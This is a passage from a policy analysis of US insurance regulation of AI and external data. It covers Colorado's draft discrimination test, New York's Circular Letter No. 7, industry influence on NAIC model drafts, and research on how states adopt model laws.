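Each racial term equals 1 for applicants in that group and 0 for everyone else, so the *b* values measure differences from White applicants. The insurer may control for policy type, the amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use. It then checks each group for a statistically significant difference, which the draft defines as a p-value below 0.05, and converts any it finds into percentage points. A difference of five points or more triggers further testing, and a smaller one ends the inquiry.

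**Testing premiums.** A linear regression with the same controls compares premiums per $1,000 of cover across groups. Further testing follows if a group's difference is statistically significant and its premium is at least 5% above the average for all policies. If the average were $2.00, the threshold would be $2.10.

An insurer that crosses either threshold must look for the cause by running a regression on all its underwriting variables, then running it again with race added. If the coefficient on any external data variable changes, that variable and the model using it count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft. The insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to remedy the outcome.

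The five-point and 5% thresholds therefore determine only whether an insurer has to investigate. The draft sets no tolerance for the final stage, where any change in a coefficient counts.

### New York's three steps

New York's insurance regulator avoided fixed thresholds. Debevoise & Plimpton's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) describes the state's Circular Letter No. 7, issued on July 11, 2024. Like the NAIC's bulletin, the letter creates no new law. It covers only underwriting and pricing, and applies to AI systems whether or not they use external data.

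The letter asks insurers to proceed as follows:

1. Check whether the data or AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class or on similarly situated customers. If there is no initial sign of one, stop.
2. If there is, look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Without one, change the system and start again.
3. If there is an explanation, search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet the business need. If one exists, switch to it and test again. If not, keep monitoring the system and repeat the search at least once a year.

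The search for an alternative goes beyond Colorado's draft. Home insurance offers an example of what such a search can produce. In the 1990s, fair housing groups challenged insurers' use of a house's age and value in underwriting, because homes in minority neighbourhoods tended to be older and cheaper. According to the Center for Economic Justice, insurers responded with more detailed criteria, such as the type of electrical system and the condition of the roof. An old house with a new roof could then qualify based on its condition.

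New York's January 2024 draft would have required insurers to demonstrate that external data did not act as a proxy for unfair discrimination. Under the less strict final letter, insurers should evaluate how far the data correlates with a protected class and, if it does, consider whether a "legitimate business necessity" requires its use (Mayer Brown, 2024). An insurer can comply by weighing the evidence and keeping the variable.

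The letter suggests several statistical measures but sets no pass mark. Insurers should test a system before they put it into use, at least once a year afterwards, and whenever they make a material change. Connecticut may also add testing duties. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on December 4 that insurers there would also need ways to halt unauthorized actions by AI.

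### A worked example

Whether an insurer has a problem can depend on the choice of measure. In this invented example, a life insurer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and approves them as follows.

| Applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 760 of 800 (95%) | 534 of 600 (89%) |
| Smokers | 140 of 200 (70%) | 256 of 400 (64%) |
| All | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 790 of 1,000 (79%) |

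The overall gap is 11 percentage points, but group B includes more smokers, whom the insurer turns down more often. If group B had the same share of smokers as group A, the insurer would approve 84% of its applicants. Smoking therefore explains five points of the gap, leaving six unexplained. The logistic regression in Colorado's draft gives almost the same remaining gap, 6.1 points, with a p-value far below 0.05. Because this gap exceeds five points, the insurer would have to test its variables.

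One of the measures in New York's letter is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. Here it is 79 ÷ 90, or 0.88. US employment regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign. This insurer's ratio is above that threshold even before adjusting for smoking.

For a far more selective product, an insurer might approve 16% of group A and 12% of group B, with no difference between the groups in smoking or the other controls. The gap is four points, so Colorado's draft would require no further testing. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. A fixed gap in points flags more disparities than a ratio when approval rates are high, but fewer when they are low.

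The ratio also depends on which outcome the insurer counts. For the first product, the insurer rejects 21% of group B and 10% of group A, a ratio of about two to one. An insurer free to choose its own measure could report only the approval ratio, which is 0.88. New York's letter reduces this risk by encouraging insurers to use several measures, including one based on the odds of denial.

Small samples can also hide a gap. If the first insurer had only 100 applicants from each group and approved them at roughly the same rates as before, the p-value would rise to about 0.2. Under Colorado's draft, the inquiry would end there, even though members of group B would face the same disadvantage.

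### Objections to the test

Life insurers disliked Colorado's approach from early on. Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers called it "extremely prescriptive" and said the information it required would not lend itself to useful analysis, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional body that supported the state's aim, gave the most specific criticism of the draft test, raising problems with nearly every stage.

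Its first concern was the inference of race, because the result can depend on which census an insurer uses and whether it assigns each person to a single group or works with probabilities. Two insurers with identical customers could therefore reach different conclusions. The main reply is that regulators have few alternatives, since Colorado's statute does not require insurers to ask about race and New York does not expect them to collect more personal data for testing. Insurers would also use the estimates only to compare groups, not to decide anyone's application.

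Random errors in the estimates would mix the groups together and usually make a real gap look smaller, which would favour insurers. But BIFSG relies partly on location, so its errors may vary with neighbourhood and income, and the measured gap could be too large or too small. Requiring every insurer to use the same census data and method would at least make the results comparable.

The Academy also asked why insurers could not control for health history, which life insurers have good reason to consider. In the worked example, a difference in health between the groups might explain the remaining six points. The draft partly addresses this by including health history in the later regression on all underwriting variables. A false positive at the first stage would take up the insurer's time but would not by itself establish discrimination.

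That makes the draft depend heavily on the later stage, which is its weakest part. The Academy pointed out that adding a variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients. In a linear regression comparing two racial groups, adding race changes another variable's coefficient by *b* × *d*, where *b* is the remaining effect of race on the outcome and *d* measures how closely the variable tracks race once the others are taken into account. With real data, neither is likely to be exactly zero, so the coefficient of almost any external variable would change, and the draft would deem that variable discriminatory.

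The test could also miss the proxies it was meant to find. The draft uses the insurer's own decisions as the outcome. If the software never receives an applicant's race, race can affect those decisions only through the variables the software does receive. If the regression included all those variables and reproduced the software's rules exactly, race would have no remaining effect, so *b* would be zero. Adding race would change no other coefficient, even that of a ZIP code that closely tracked race. The changes insurers did find might therefore reflect a poorly fitting regression more than discrimination.

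Using deaths or claims as the outcome would come closer to the question in the statute. If ZIP code predicted deaths much less well once race was added to the regression, part of its predictive power would have come from standing in for race. If it still predicted deaths about as well, the insurer would have evidence that ZIP code was measuring risk. Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton read New York's letter in a similar way. They think a variable is not a proxy if it still predicts risk in tests that control for the protected class, though they accept that others may read the letter more broadly.

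The insurers' broadest objection is that pricing by risk is different from bias. The property and casualty association told the NAIC in 2020 that insurance works by separating risks, so customers will always pay different amounts. The Center for Economic Justice replied that a correlation alone has never been enough to justify a rating factor, and cited the 99.3% correlation between Maine's divorce rate and margarine consumption from 2000 to 2009. Both points are sound, and Colorado's statute accommodates them by prohibiting only an outcome that exceeds a reasonable correlation with risk. Insurers have a stronger case against the draft test than against the statute, because the test never measures that excess; none of its regressions includes losses.

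Their association, the American Council of Life Insurers, eventually proposed its own test in an alternative draft in June 2024, which let insurers choose how to infer race. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the flexibility but doubted that every insurer would have enough Colorado applications to produce a statistically significant result. After another meeting that September, the Academy agreed with participants that premiums were generally a poor outcome to test because they depend on many factors outside the models. By then the dispute had moved on from whether to test and was mostly about how to do it.

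### Enforcing a duty without the test

Insurers' annual reports are supposed to describe their quantitative testing, but they cannot do so fully while the test is missing. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from that item in 2024 and 2025 but required it in later reports. On June 10, 2026, the Division reissued the bulletin, removing the waiver's end date and extending the waiver to car and health insurers, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The waiver for each line of insurance lasts until the Division adopts a testing rule.

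Colorado's statutory ban on unfair discrimination remains in force, and the commissioner can investigate any insurer's models. But without an agreed test, the commissioner would have to show in each case that a disadvantage went beyond what the risk could reasonably explain. An insurer can attest that it has the required committees, inventories and procedures without reporting how its models treat different racial groups.

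## Who drafts the text, and what industry changes in it

Regulators and legislators have the final vote on a text, but the companies it will govern comment on nearly every draft. These companies know their own systems best, and they employ people to follow the drafting. When Colorado drafted a test for life insurers, the insurers' association wrote a rival version. Industry involvement goes back decades, and a committee of insurance associations helped write the model rating laws of 1946.

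Nobody can observe influence directly, but the NAIC publishes successive drafts, and its minutes record many of the requests for changes. Comparing the drafts with the requests shows who got what they asked for, but not why regulators agreed. It also misses proposals that regulators never wrote down because they expected industry to defeat them.

### How drafting works in practice

At the NAIC, a working group of state regulators is responsible for each text, and a few of its members usually write the first draft. The NAIC then "exposes" the draft (publishes it for comment), often for one or two months. Anyone may send a letter or speak when the group discusses the comments. The group revises the draft and may expose it again. The NAIC (2025) promises "the broadest possible access" to its meetings but reserves the right to close some, for instance to discuss particular companies.

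Since 1992 the NAIC has also paid for selected consumer representatives to travel to its national meetings. The agenda in its *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) set aside 90 minutes for an open session of the consumer liaison committee. Travel money does not pay for the weeks of reading and writing between meetings, work that trade associations can assign to their staff. Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, for example, spoke on the AI model bulletin in 2023 and was still following the NAIC's work on AI in 2026.

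The NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) cover three open meetings that summer on two drafts, one on companies that sell data and models to insurers and one on privacy. The table counts the speakers from outside the insurance departments.

| Outside speakers | Vendors, July 16 | Vendors, August 12 | Privacy, August 13 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
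| Insurers, agents and data vendors | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Consumer advocates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Others | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The others were a lawyer, an accountant, a seller of AI governance software, an anti-fraud group and a state legislator. Three meetings are a small sample, but it matters when each group spoke. Consumer advocates raised questions at the July meeting, where the chair walked through the vendor draft. In August, when the group reviewed the comments on that draft, every outside speaker came from industry.

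Regulators are short of people too. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut said in August that insurers and vendors have many staff with skills that insurance departments lack. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania mentioned 7,000 property and casualty rate filings in that state alone. A department with that workload has to rely on companies to explain how their models work, and those explanations can shape the rule.

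Policymakers and industry also meet outside the formal sessions. The programme for NCOIL's November 2026 meeting included a one-hour reception for policymakers, sponsors and the organization's corporate and institutional partners. In a statement carried by Targeted News Service on December 4, 2026, the NAIC complained that recent media coverage had sensationalized "meeting and hospitality details" of its own fall meeting. The effect of receptions on the texts is unknown, because they produce no drafts to compare.

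### The AI model bulletin and the word "bias"

Regulators from 15 states helped draft the AI model bulletin, and the NAIC released three versions for comment in 2023, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*. The drafters had removed "bias" from the list of defined terms by the time the technology committee met in December to approve the third version, although the word still appeared in five places.

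Klarkowski objected to all five, saying they encouraged insurers to test for bias and expected them to have controls to minimize it, although the statutes behind the bulletin contained no such standard. This was a serious legal point because a bulletin can only interpret existing duties. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, proposed addressing it by replacing "bias" with "unfair discrimination", which those statutes do prohibit. North Dakota's commissioner, Jon Godfread, suggested the same change.

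Doug Ommen of Iowa doubted that regulators and insurers all understood "unfair discrimination" the same way. He thought it might be better to delete "bias" because "we don't really have agreement on what it is", InsuranceNewsNet reported. Michael Conway of Colorado proposed "statistical bias", a narrower term that would usually mean a systematic error in a model's predictions. The committee kept "bias" and sent the bulletin on for adoption, with Iowa abstaining.

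So industry and the consumer advocate both failed to get their last requests on bias. The earlier deletion of the definition probably mattered more, because each insurer can now decide what "bias analysis" covers. Neither InsuranceNewsNet nor Carlton Fields names anyone who asked for that deletion. It may have been a concession to insurers, or the regulators may have been unable to agree on a definition.

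The committee accepted one late change, that insurers should audit their vendors only as far as their contracts allow. An insurer already needs permission to inspect another company's models. The change also means that an insurer whose contract lacks audit rights has no audit to carry out. The bulletin asks insurers to seek these rights where appropriate, but a small insurer may have little power to demand them from a large vendor.

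### The framework for data and model vendors

Regulators soon began working on a way to oversee vendors directly. Vendors do not need an insurance licence, and insurers often cannot explain what they buy from them. McKenney said insurers in Pennsylvania do not see their vendors' data sets or model details. Ommen said vendors in Iowa had been registering as "advisory organizations", a legal category that does not fit them, and that he had to choose between revoking those registrations and finding an alternative.

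Mary Block of Vermont reminded colleagues that the project started after insurers and vendors complained about dealing with fifty states without a uniform framework. Industry's disagreement was over what the framework should contain.

Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft, which the NAIC released for public comment in December 2025. The table lists its terms beside those of the draft released on July 8, 2026. The first draft's terms are given as described in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Dec. 11, 2025, Minutes* (2025) and Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025).

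| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of insurance | Property and casualty, health, life | Property and casualty |
| Uses covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing, underwriting |
| Registration | Required, with state insurance departments, before insurers use the product | Voluntary, in one registry hosted by the NAIC |
| Filing of data and models | Discretionary | Required where an insurer uses them, either from the insurer or from the vendor |
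| Annual attestation by the vendor | It follows the governance requirements | Its governance is effective, and its data and models comply with insurance law |

The second draft covers much less than the first but sets stricter requirements for what it still covers. Vendors would have to report material changes to a model without waiting for the annual attestation. If a vendor refused to cooperate, a regulator could bar insurers in the state from using its products. Counting only the lines of insurance and uses removed would therefore overstate what industry won.

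The NAIC received 23 comment letters on the first draft. According to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026), most commenters supported consumer protection and oversight of AI in general, but they warned that compulsory registration might be costly and discourage innovation, that states might lack the legal authority to regulate vendors, and that trade secrets might leak. They also considered terms such as "data" and "direct consumer impact" too broad. Several suggested covering only certain uses, such as pricing and underwriting, or regulating how insurers use vendors' tools instead of regulating the vendors.

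In March 2026 the working group agreed to start with pricing and underwriting, according to the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026). The group's chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, later said it chose the narrower scope because vendors' models are common and consequential in property and casualty pricing and underwriting, and because states already have experience reviewing them there. He said later phases might cover other uses, but gave no dates.

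Those are good reasons for choosing where to begin, but they do not make the other uses less risky. The July draft leaves out utilization review, in which health insurers decide whether a treatment is necessary, although the American Medical Association had complained of AI denying coverage with little human oversight. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association asked the group not to assume that the finished framework would suit other lines of insurance, and Lapham agreed to evaluate those lines separately.

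The change from compulsory to voluntary registration is harder to trace. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the working group still expected in March to keep the requirement, which was meant to make vendors visible to regulators without putting them through a full licensing process. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, also reported that the registry was not designed as a licence. By July 8 registration was voluntary. The minutes list two meetings in between, on April 9 and June 29, both closed to the public.

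McKenney explained in August that compulsory registration would probably require a law in each state and that the results might not be uniform, whereas regulators could set up a voluntary registry themselves. The legal obstacle was real, but the commenters who pointed it out also preferred not to have compulsory registration. Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute had asked in July why the registry should not be mandatory if it benefited both sides, and the minutes of that meeting record no answer.

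The July draft drew 11 letters. Their main themes were:

- vendors would have to certify compliance that they do not control;
- states differ in how well they protect vendors' confidential filings;
- registration might not be voluntary in practice, since a regulator could restrict the use of an uncooperative vendor's products;
- the draft needed an objective definition of a material change;
- the framework duplicated filings and oversight that states already have.

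On the first of these, two companies identified the same flaw but proposed very different repairs. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which sells property analytics, pointed out that a vendor does not decide how an insurer uses a score or in which states. Rehor proposed that vendors attest only that the product they license complies with the law, with insurers answering for its use. Laura Panesso of the data company Verisk wanted vendors to attest that they had reviewed their products in conjunction with the law, not that the products complied with it. A vendor that had carried out this review could then license an unlawful product without making a false statement, which it could not do under Rehor's version.

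The same difference appeared over sanctions. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked that insurers not lose access to a tool merely because its vendor declined to take part or to disclose proprietary information. This change would remove the draft's main consequence for vendors that refuse to cooperate. Rehor accepted that regulators could ban a vendor's models but wanted safeguards that would slow the process. Bans would be limited to sufficiently serious problems, and the vendor would first get written notice and time to fix them.

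Two groups were less willing to work from the draft. Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council said the registry would create a new bureaucracy with unclear benefits for vendors and publicly identify which vendors insurers use. McKenney and Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada replied that this information is already public in states' rate filings. Klarkowski said that the framework duplicated existing rules and that the mutual insurers had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. Chou asked for a specific list of the duplications.

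Lapham hoped to have a final text ready for the NAIC's fall meeting, but said this depended on how the work went over the following three or four months. The NAIC's *Events & Meetings* page lists that meeting for November 14–17, 2026, in Dallas.

### Privacy: which text to start from

In the vendor framework, industry sought changes to a draft. On privacy, the regulators ended up replacing the draft altogether.

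The NAIC's privacy regulation for insurers (#672) dates from 2000. It implements the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law that lets customers opt out of some sharing of their financial data. In early 2023 an NAIC working group published a proposed replacement, the Insurance Consumer Privacy Protection Model Law (#674). It relied more on opt-in consent, which insurers would have needed for many uses of personal data beyond the insurance transaction itself. Insurers' associations objected to the consent rules, to limits on how long companies could keep data and to the departure from the federal approach. In 2024 the working group set #674 aside and began revising #672.

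After that decision, consumer advocates have to explain why sharing data should require consent, because the draft now starts from #672, and opting out is already the rule for most financial data. When the draft started from #674, insurers had to explain why they should be free to share data without consent.

On July 24, 2026, the group released a full draft of the revised #672 for comment until September 22. Dan Bumpus of Virginia called the draft a compromise and listed its features: better notices, rights to see, correct and delete personal information, and a limited set of opt-in rights. The draft keeps the old regulation's exceptions that let insurers share data with service providers and for joint marketing. Steve Elkins, a Minnesota legislator, welcomed its similarity to several states' general privacy laws.

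Industry's comments in August suggest that it did not get everything it wanted when the starting text changed. The mutual insurers still objected to the opt-in provisions, and the American Council of Life Insurers asked the group to preserve the federal opt-out approach. Independent agents wanted small businesses exempted from a section on contracts with service providers. They suggested regulating those providers directly, but Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer of Rhode Island, who chairs the group, pointed out that insurance regulators have no authority over them.

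Consumer advocates asked for stricter rules. Ken Klein proposed a general presumption that insurers need consent to share information for any purpose beyond the transaction the customer requested, which would restore much of #674's approach. Harold Ting asked for a ban on "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make.

Dwyer hoped to finish the revision of #672 by December 2026, depending on the comments. That would be almost four years after the first draft of #674. Insurers would still operate under the older rules until states adopted the revision. The delay has therefore given opponents of #674 much of what they wanted, whatever the final text contains.

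### Credit scores: a rule that industry supported

Industry sometimes supports a rule rather than trying to weaken or delay it. In 2002 it supported NCOIL's Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance, one of the first model laws on algorithmic pricing.

By then, many car and home insurers were using a customer's credit history to calculate an insurance score, a number meant to predict claims. Consumer groups wanted states to ban the practice because people on low incomes and members of some minorities tend to have worse credit records. The NCOIL act permits it with conditions:

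- a score may not use income, gender, address, ethnic group, religion, marital status or nationality;
- an insurer may not refuse, cancel or decline to renew a policy solely because of credit information;
- it must tell applicants that it may use their credit information, and explain the main reasons if it takes action against them;
- it must recalculate the price if the credit report turns out to contain an error;
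- it must file its scoring model with the insurance department, which treats the model as a trade secret.

Examiners can easily test several of these duties, such as whether an insurer sent a notice or filed a model. But the ban on relying "solely" on credit information barely constrains insurers, because they can comply by considering one other underwriting factor. The list of forbidden inputs also does not prevent proxy discrimination.

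More than two dozen states enacted laws based on the NCOIL act. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts went much further and do not allow credit scores in car insurance pricing, and Maryland bans their use for home insurance. In the states that followed NCOIL, the new laws expressly permitted insurers to use credit scores and gave customers notices and corrections they had previously lacked.

The act's defenders could cite *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used car insurance policies from five companies to test whether scores predicted claims. The scores did predict claims, even when the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, so they were not mainly a proxy for race. Black and Hispanic customers nevertheless had lower scores on average and would pay more as a result. The evidence supports the insurers' claim about prediction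 but does not settle whether the difference in prices is acceptable. FTC commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented from the report, partly because the industry had supplied the data voluntarily.

Insurers in the stricter states sell car policies without credit scores, which weakens any claim that a ban is unworkable. But if scores predict claims, a ban shifts some of the cost from customers with poor credit to customers with good credit. A legislature has to decide whether that is fair, because insurance experts cannot settle that question for it.

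### Telling expertise from capture

Insurers and vendors can reasonably defend their role in drafting. They know how the systems work, and regulators who ignore them may demand the impossible, as the vendor attestation would have done. An association that loses an argument at the NAIC can repeat it in all fifty states, so a concession during drafting may be necessary to get the rule enacted at all. The credit-scoring act spread widely with industry's support, but wide adoption is a poor measure of how well a rule protects customers, particularly when the regulated companies wanted it.

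Research on other agencies suggests that business gets more from the comment process than other commenters do. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters requested with the changes between the proposed and final rules. Agencies tended to make the changes business commenters wanted but not those others wanted, and business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. The study did not cover insurance, and business's greater influence could partly reflect better-informed comments.

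The evidence from insurance is more about supervision than drafting. In *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, economist Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva compared state insurance commissioners who later took jobs in the industry with those who did not. Those who joined the industry had been more lenient in overseeing insurers' finances while in office. This makes it plausible that career prospects also affect how commissioners respond to comments on a draft, but the study did not examine model laws.

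Schwarcz, a former consumer representative at the NAIC, has studied whether such programmes can counter industry's influence and thinks they can help if they are well designed. The 2026 vendor meetings illustrate one condition, continued attendance, because a question a representative asks in July has little effect if nobody is there to press it when the group discusses revisions in August.

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than industry influence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define it as regulation that industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, then show that the rule moved away from it and that industry intended and caused the move. None of the four insurance cases meets that standard. The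 vendor framework has the strongest evidence of causation, because commenters asked for a narrower scope and got it, but a phased start could still serve the public if the later phases follow.

Better evidence would start with the reasons companies give. An objection based on expertise includes a claim that others can check, such as a list of the rules that a registry would duplicate. A narrow change can also resolve it. Limiting the vendor's attestation to the product it licenses solves the problem that Rehor described, so a regulator who instead dropped the promise of legal compliance entirely would give up more than the objection required.

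If an association predicts that a rule will deprive insurers of essential tools or drive them out of the market, researchers can look at what happened in a state that imposed it anyway. For the vendor framework, they could also repeat the Yackees' method by listing each request in the 23 letters and the later 11, recording who made it and what reason they gave, and checking it against the next draft. If regulators accepted well-supported requests from consumer advocates as often as those from companies, expertise would explain companies' influence better than capture would. If they accepted companies' requests whether or not the reasons could be checked, the case for capture would be much stronger.

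## What makes states adopt a model law

After the NAIC adopts a model law, each state can enact it, rewrite it or ignore it. By March 2026, 49 jurisdictions had enacted a set of amendments from 2020, but none had enacted a set from 2023. Both sets concern insurers' finances, and the NAIC adopted both by at least a two-thirds vote, so support among commissioners does not explain the difference.

*The market for model laws*, by Alexander and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on why states adopt model laws. It covers 197 NAIC models, most of those the NAIC has written. The NAIC had developed 215 by 2021, according to Le Moyne College's *Faculty Research Spotlight* (2021), a profile of Jingshu Luo, one of the researchers.

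### Inferring who follows whom

Legislatures rarely record which state they copied, so Alexander and colleagues used a network algorithm to infer how model laws spread from state to state. Such algorithms use the order in which states adopt many different laws. The invented dates below illustrate the method.

| Law | NAIC adopts | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2009 |
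| 2 | 2002 | 2004 | 2005 | 2003 |
| 3 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Never |
| 4 | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 | 2018 |

On all four laws, state B acts a year or two after state A and longer after the NAIC. A simple algorithm could score each possible source for each law, using a formula such as e^(−gap in years) that gives shorter gaps higher scores, and then add up the scores. As a source for state B, state A scores 1.24, the NAIC 0.37 and state C 0.14, so the algorithm would draw an arrow from A to B. The highest-scoring source for state A is the NAIC.

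One law would not be enough to draw these arrows, because one state can adopt a law after another by chance. Chance matters much less across nearly 200 laws, but a state can consistently follow another for reasons other than influence. The Texas legislature, for example, holds a regular session only every second year, so it could adopt many laws later than a neighbour without being influenced by it.

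Alexander and colleagues found that the NAIC is central to the network and that its influence has grown over time. Some centrality is expected, since the NAIC publishes each model before states can adopt it and is a possible source for every adoption. But the NAIC also published first in earlier decades, so this does not explain the growth. States may now take texts straight from the NAIC instead of waiting to see what other states do. Deadlines could produce a similar pattern, though. If thirty states enact a law in the same two years, it is hard to tell from the dates which states followed which, and the NAIC looks more important as their common source.

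### Which laws spread, and to which states

To explain adoption, researchers usually estimate the chance that a state still without a law will adopt it in a given year. If that chance is *h*, a typical model is:

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b* × features of the law + *c* × features of the state + *d* × earlier adoptions by similar or nearby states

Small differences in *h* add up. If *h* were 5% a year, about 14% of states would have the law after three years. Meeting the NAIC's goal of adoption by a majority of states within three years would require an *h* of about 22% a year.

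Alexander and colleagues looked for influences of all three types and found that the law's features were a key influence. States were more likely to adopt a model law if it was simple, if it differed from the laws they already had, if the NAIC had recently amended it, or if they needed it for accreditation.

The finding on simplicity is plausible, since most legislators are not insurance specialists and opponents have fewer clauses to attack in a short bill. But complicated models often deal with contentious subjects, which would remain contentious even if the text were shorter.

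A model that differs from a state's existing law gives the state something it lacks. This may help explain why states with their own AI rules for insurers, such as New York and Colorado, have not issued the AI model bulletin.

The reason recent amendments help is less clear. An update may fix the problems that deterred states, and it brings the model back to the attention of commissioners and NAIC staff. The NAIC may instead be choosing to amend models that states already want, in which case amending an unpopular model would achieve little. The annuity disclosure regulation may offer a small test, because few states had adopted its 2021 amendments when the NAIC authorized new ones in August 2026.

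The study found no statistically significant effect from various internal characteristics of states. Research on policy diffusion, the spread of laws from one government to another, commonly tests characteristics such as wealth and population. The result does not prove that internal characteristics have no effect, but it gives a drafter little reason to choose target states by population or wealth.

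States followed both nearby states and states with similar politics, which Le Moyne College's profile calls a "strong peer effect". Part of this effect may be similarity rather than imitation. Two conservative states may enact the same law, one after the other, because it suits conservative legislators in both. Timing helps to separate the explanations, since imitation should make a state more likely to adopt a law soon after a peer does. Even then, both states could be responding to the same hurricane or lobbying campaign.

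Using measures such as a shared border also requires researchers to assume that states' influence on each other never changes and that the measures capture all of it, according to *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* (2023), a methods paper in political science. Inferring a network from past adoptions eases this problem but has required a separate analysis. The paper's method estimates the network and the chance of adoption together. Alexander and colleagues at least have evidence from both an inferred network and observable neighbours.

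The NAIC helped fund the study with a grant. Luo was also the NAIC's research fellow in 2021, and fellows receive a stipend, NAIC data and access to its experts, according to the NAIC's *Research Fellows Program*. The finding that the NAIC is central and increasingly influential favors the funder, so it deserves more caution than the others. The results on complexity and overlap are less flattering to the NAIC, since they imply that some models failed partly because of how it wrote them or which subjects it chose.

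### The NAIC's own counts

The NAIC regularly reports how many jurisdictions have adopted its recent models. The table uses the NAIC's figures for March 9, 2026, and counts the months from the meeting at which the NAIC adopted each text. A model needs about 8.7 adoptions a year to reach 26 states within three years.

| Text | NAIC adoption | Jurisdictions | Months | Adoptions per year | Majority in three years? |
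|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding-company act, 2020 amendments | Fall 2020 | 49 | 63 | 9.3 | Possibly; the average pace was fast enough |
| Data security law | Fall 2017 | 28 | 99 | 3.4 | No |
| Pet insurance act | Summer 2022 | 16 | 43 | 4.5 | No |
| Lender-placed insurance act | Spring 2021 | 3 | 59 | 0.6 | No |
| Mortgage guaranty act, 2023 amendments | Summer 2023 | 0 | 31 | 0 | No; still none in July 2026 |

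The holding-company amendments added a group-wide capital calculation and a liquidity stress test to the rules for companies that own insurers. These are among the most technical subjects in insurance law, so complexity does not stop states from adopting a model if they face other pressure to do so. In 2021 regulators proposed making the amendments part of the accreditation standards, according to the NAIC (2023).

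The NAIC adopted a second set of amendments to the same act, on insurers in receivership, eight months after the first. By March 2026, 49 jurisdictions had adopted the first set and 28 had adopted the second. At the first set's average pace, the eight-month delay would account for about six jurisdictions of that 21-jurisdiction gap. Both sets amended the same statute and went to the same states, so the most likely explanations for the rest of the gap are the content of the amendments and the pressure behind them.

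*States Slow to Adopt NAIC Health Models* (ThinkAdvisor, 2016) reported that states were adopting models from the NAIC's financial committee more than those from its health committee. Accreditation may also explain this difference, because it is mainly about supervising insurers' solvency and so gives states more reason to adopt financial models.

Lender-placed insurance is cover that a lender buys for a property when the borrower has let the required insurance lapse. The act on it is the only complete new model in the table that has barely spread. Mortgage guaranty insurance pays lenders when borrowers default. The amendments to its model act responded to the 2008 financial crisis, but regulators had been working on them since 2013, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report* (2023). By the time legislatures could act, the crisis was 15 years old. Only a handful of companies sell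 this insurance, so most states have no such insurer to supervise and little reason to take up the amendments. The amendments' zero adoptions in the table may therefore reflect their narrow subject as much as any fault in the text.

An average adoption rate can also hide sudden changes of pace. Boyce (2019) reported in *Ohio and Michigan Adopt NAIC Model Law* that less than a year after the NAIC adopted the data security law, only South Carolina had enacted it. In *Understanding the NAIC Insurance Data Security Model Law*, the software vendor RadarFirst put the total at 10 states in June 2021 and 21 about a year later, and linked the urgency to fear of federal intervention. Only seven more jurisdictions joined over roughly the next three and a half years. RadarFirst and the NAIC may count adoptions differently, but hardly by enough to explain a jump of 11 states in one year.

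In its first year, the data security law looked likely to fail. After 42 months, 10 states had adopted it, fewer than had adopted the pet insurance law at almost the same age. The pet insurance law could still reach a majority of states, but it would probably need its own surge in adoptions, and none had started by summer 2026.

Adopting a regulation can take longer than getting a bill through the legislature. By March 2026, 49 jurisdictions had adopted the 2020 changes to the holding-company act, but only 32 had adopted those to the companion regulation, which a commissioner can issue. There was a similar gap for a model on reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Of the 46 jurisdictions that had amended their statutes by January 2022, 26 had also adopted the regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *States Continue Adoption of Amended Credit for Reinsurance Models* (2022).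 A commissioner may have to wait for the statute and then complete the state's rule-making procedure.

### What an adoption count hides

Even when many states are counted as adopting a model law, their laws may differ. The maps in the NAIC's *Implementation of 2020 Revisions to Model #440* (2023) show any state action "addressing the topic of the model", including pending bills. They carry the same caveat as the NAIC's map for the AI model bulletin, and they also do not show whether a state meets the accreditation standards. A state could appear on such a map after passing half the text or writing its own law on the subject.

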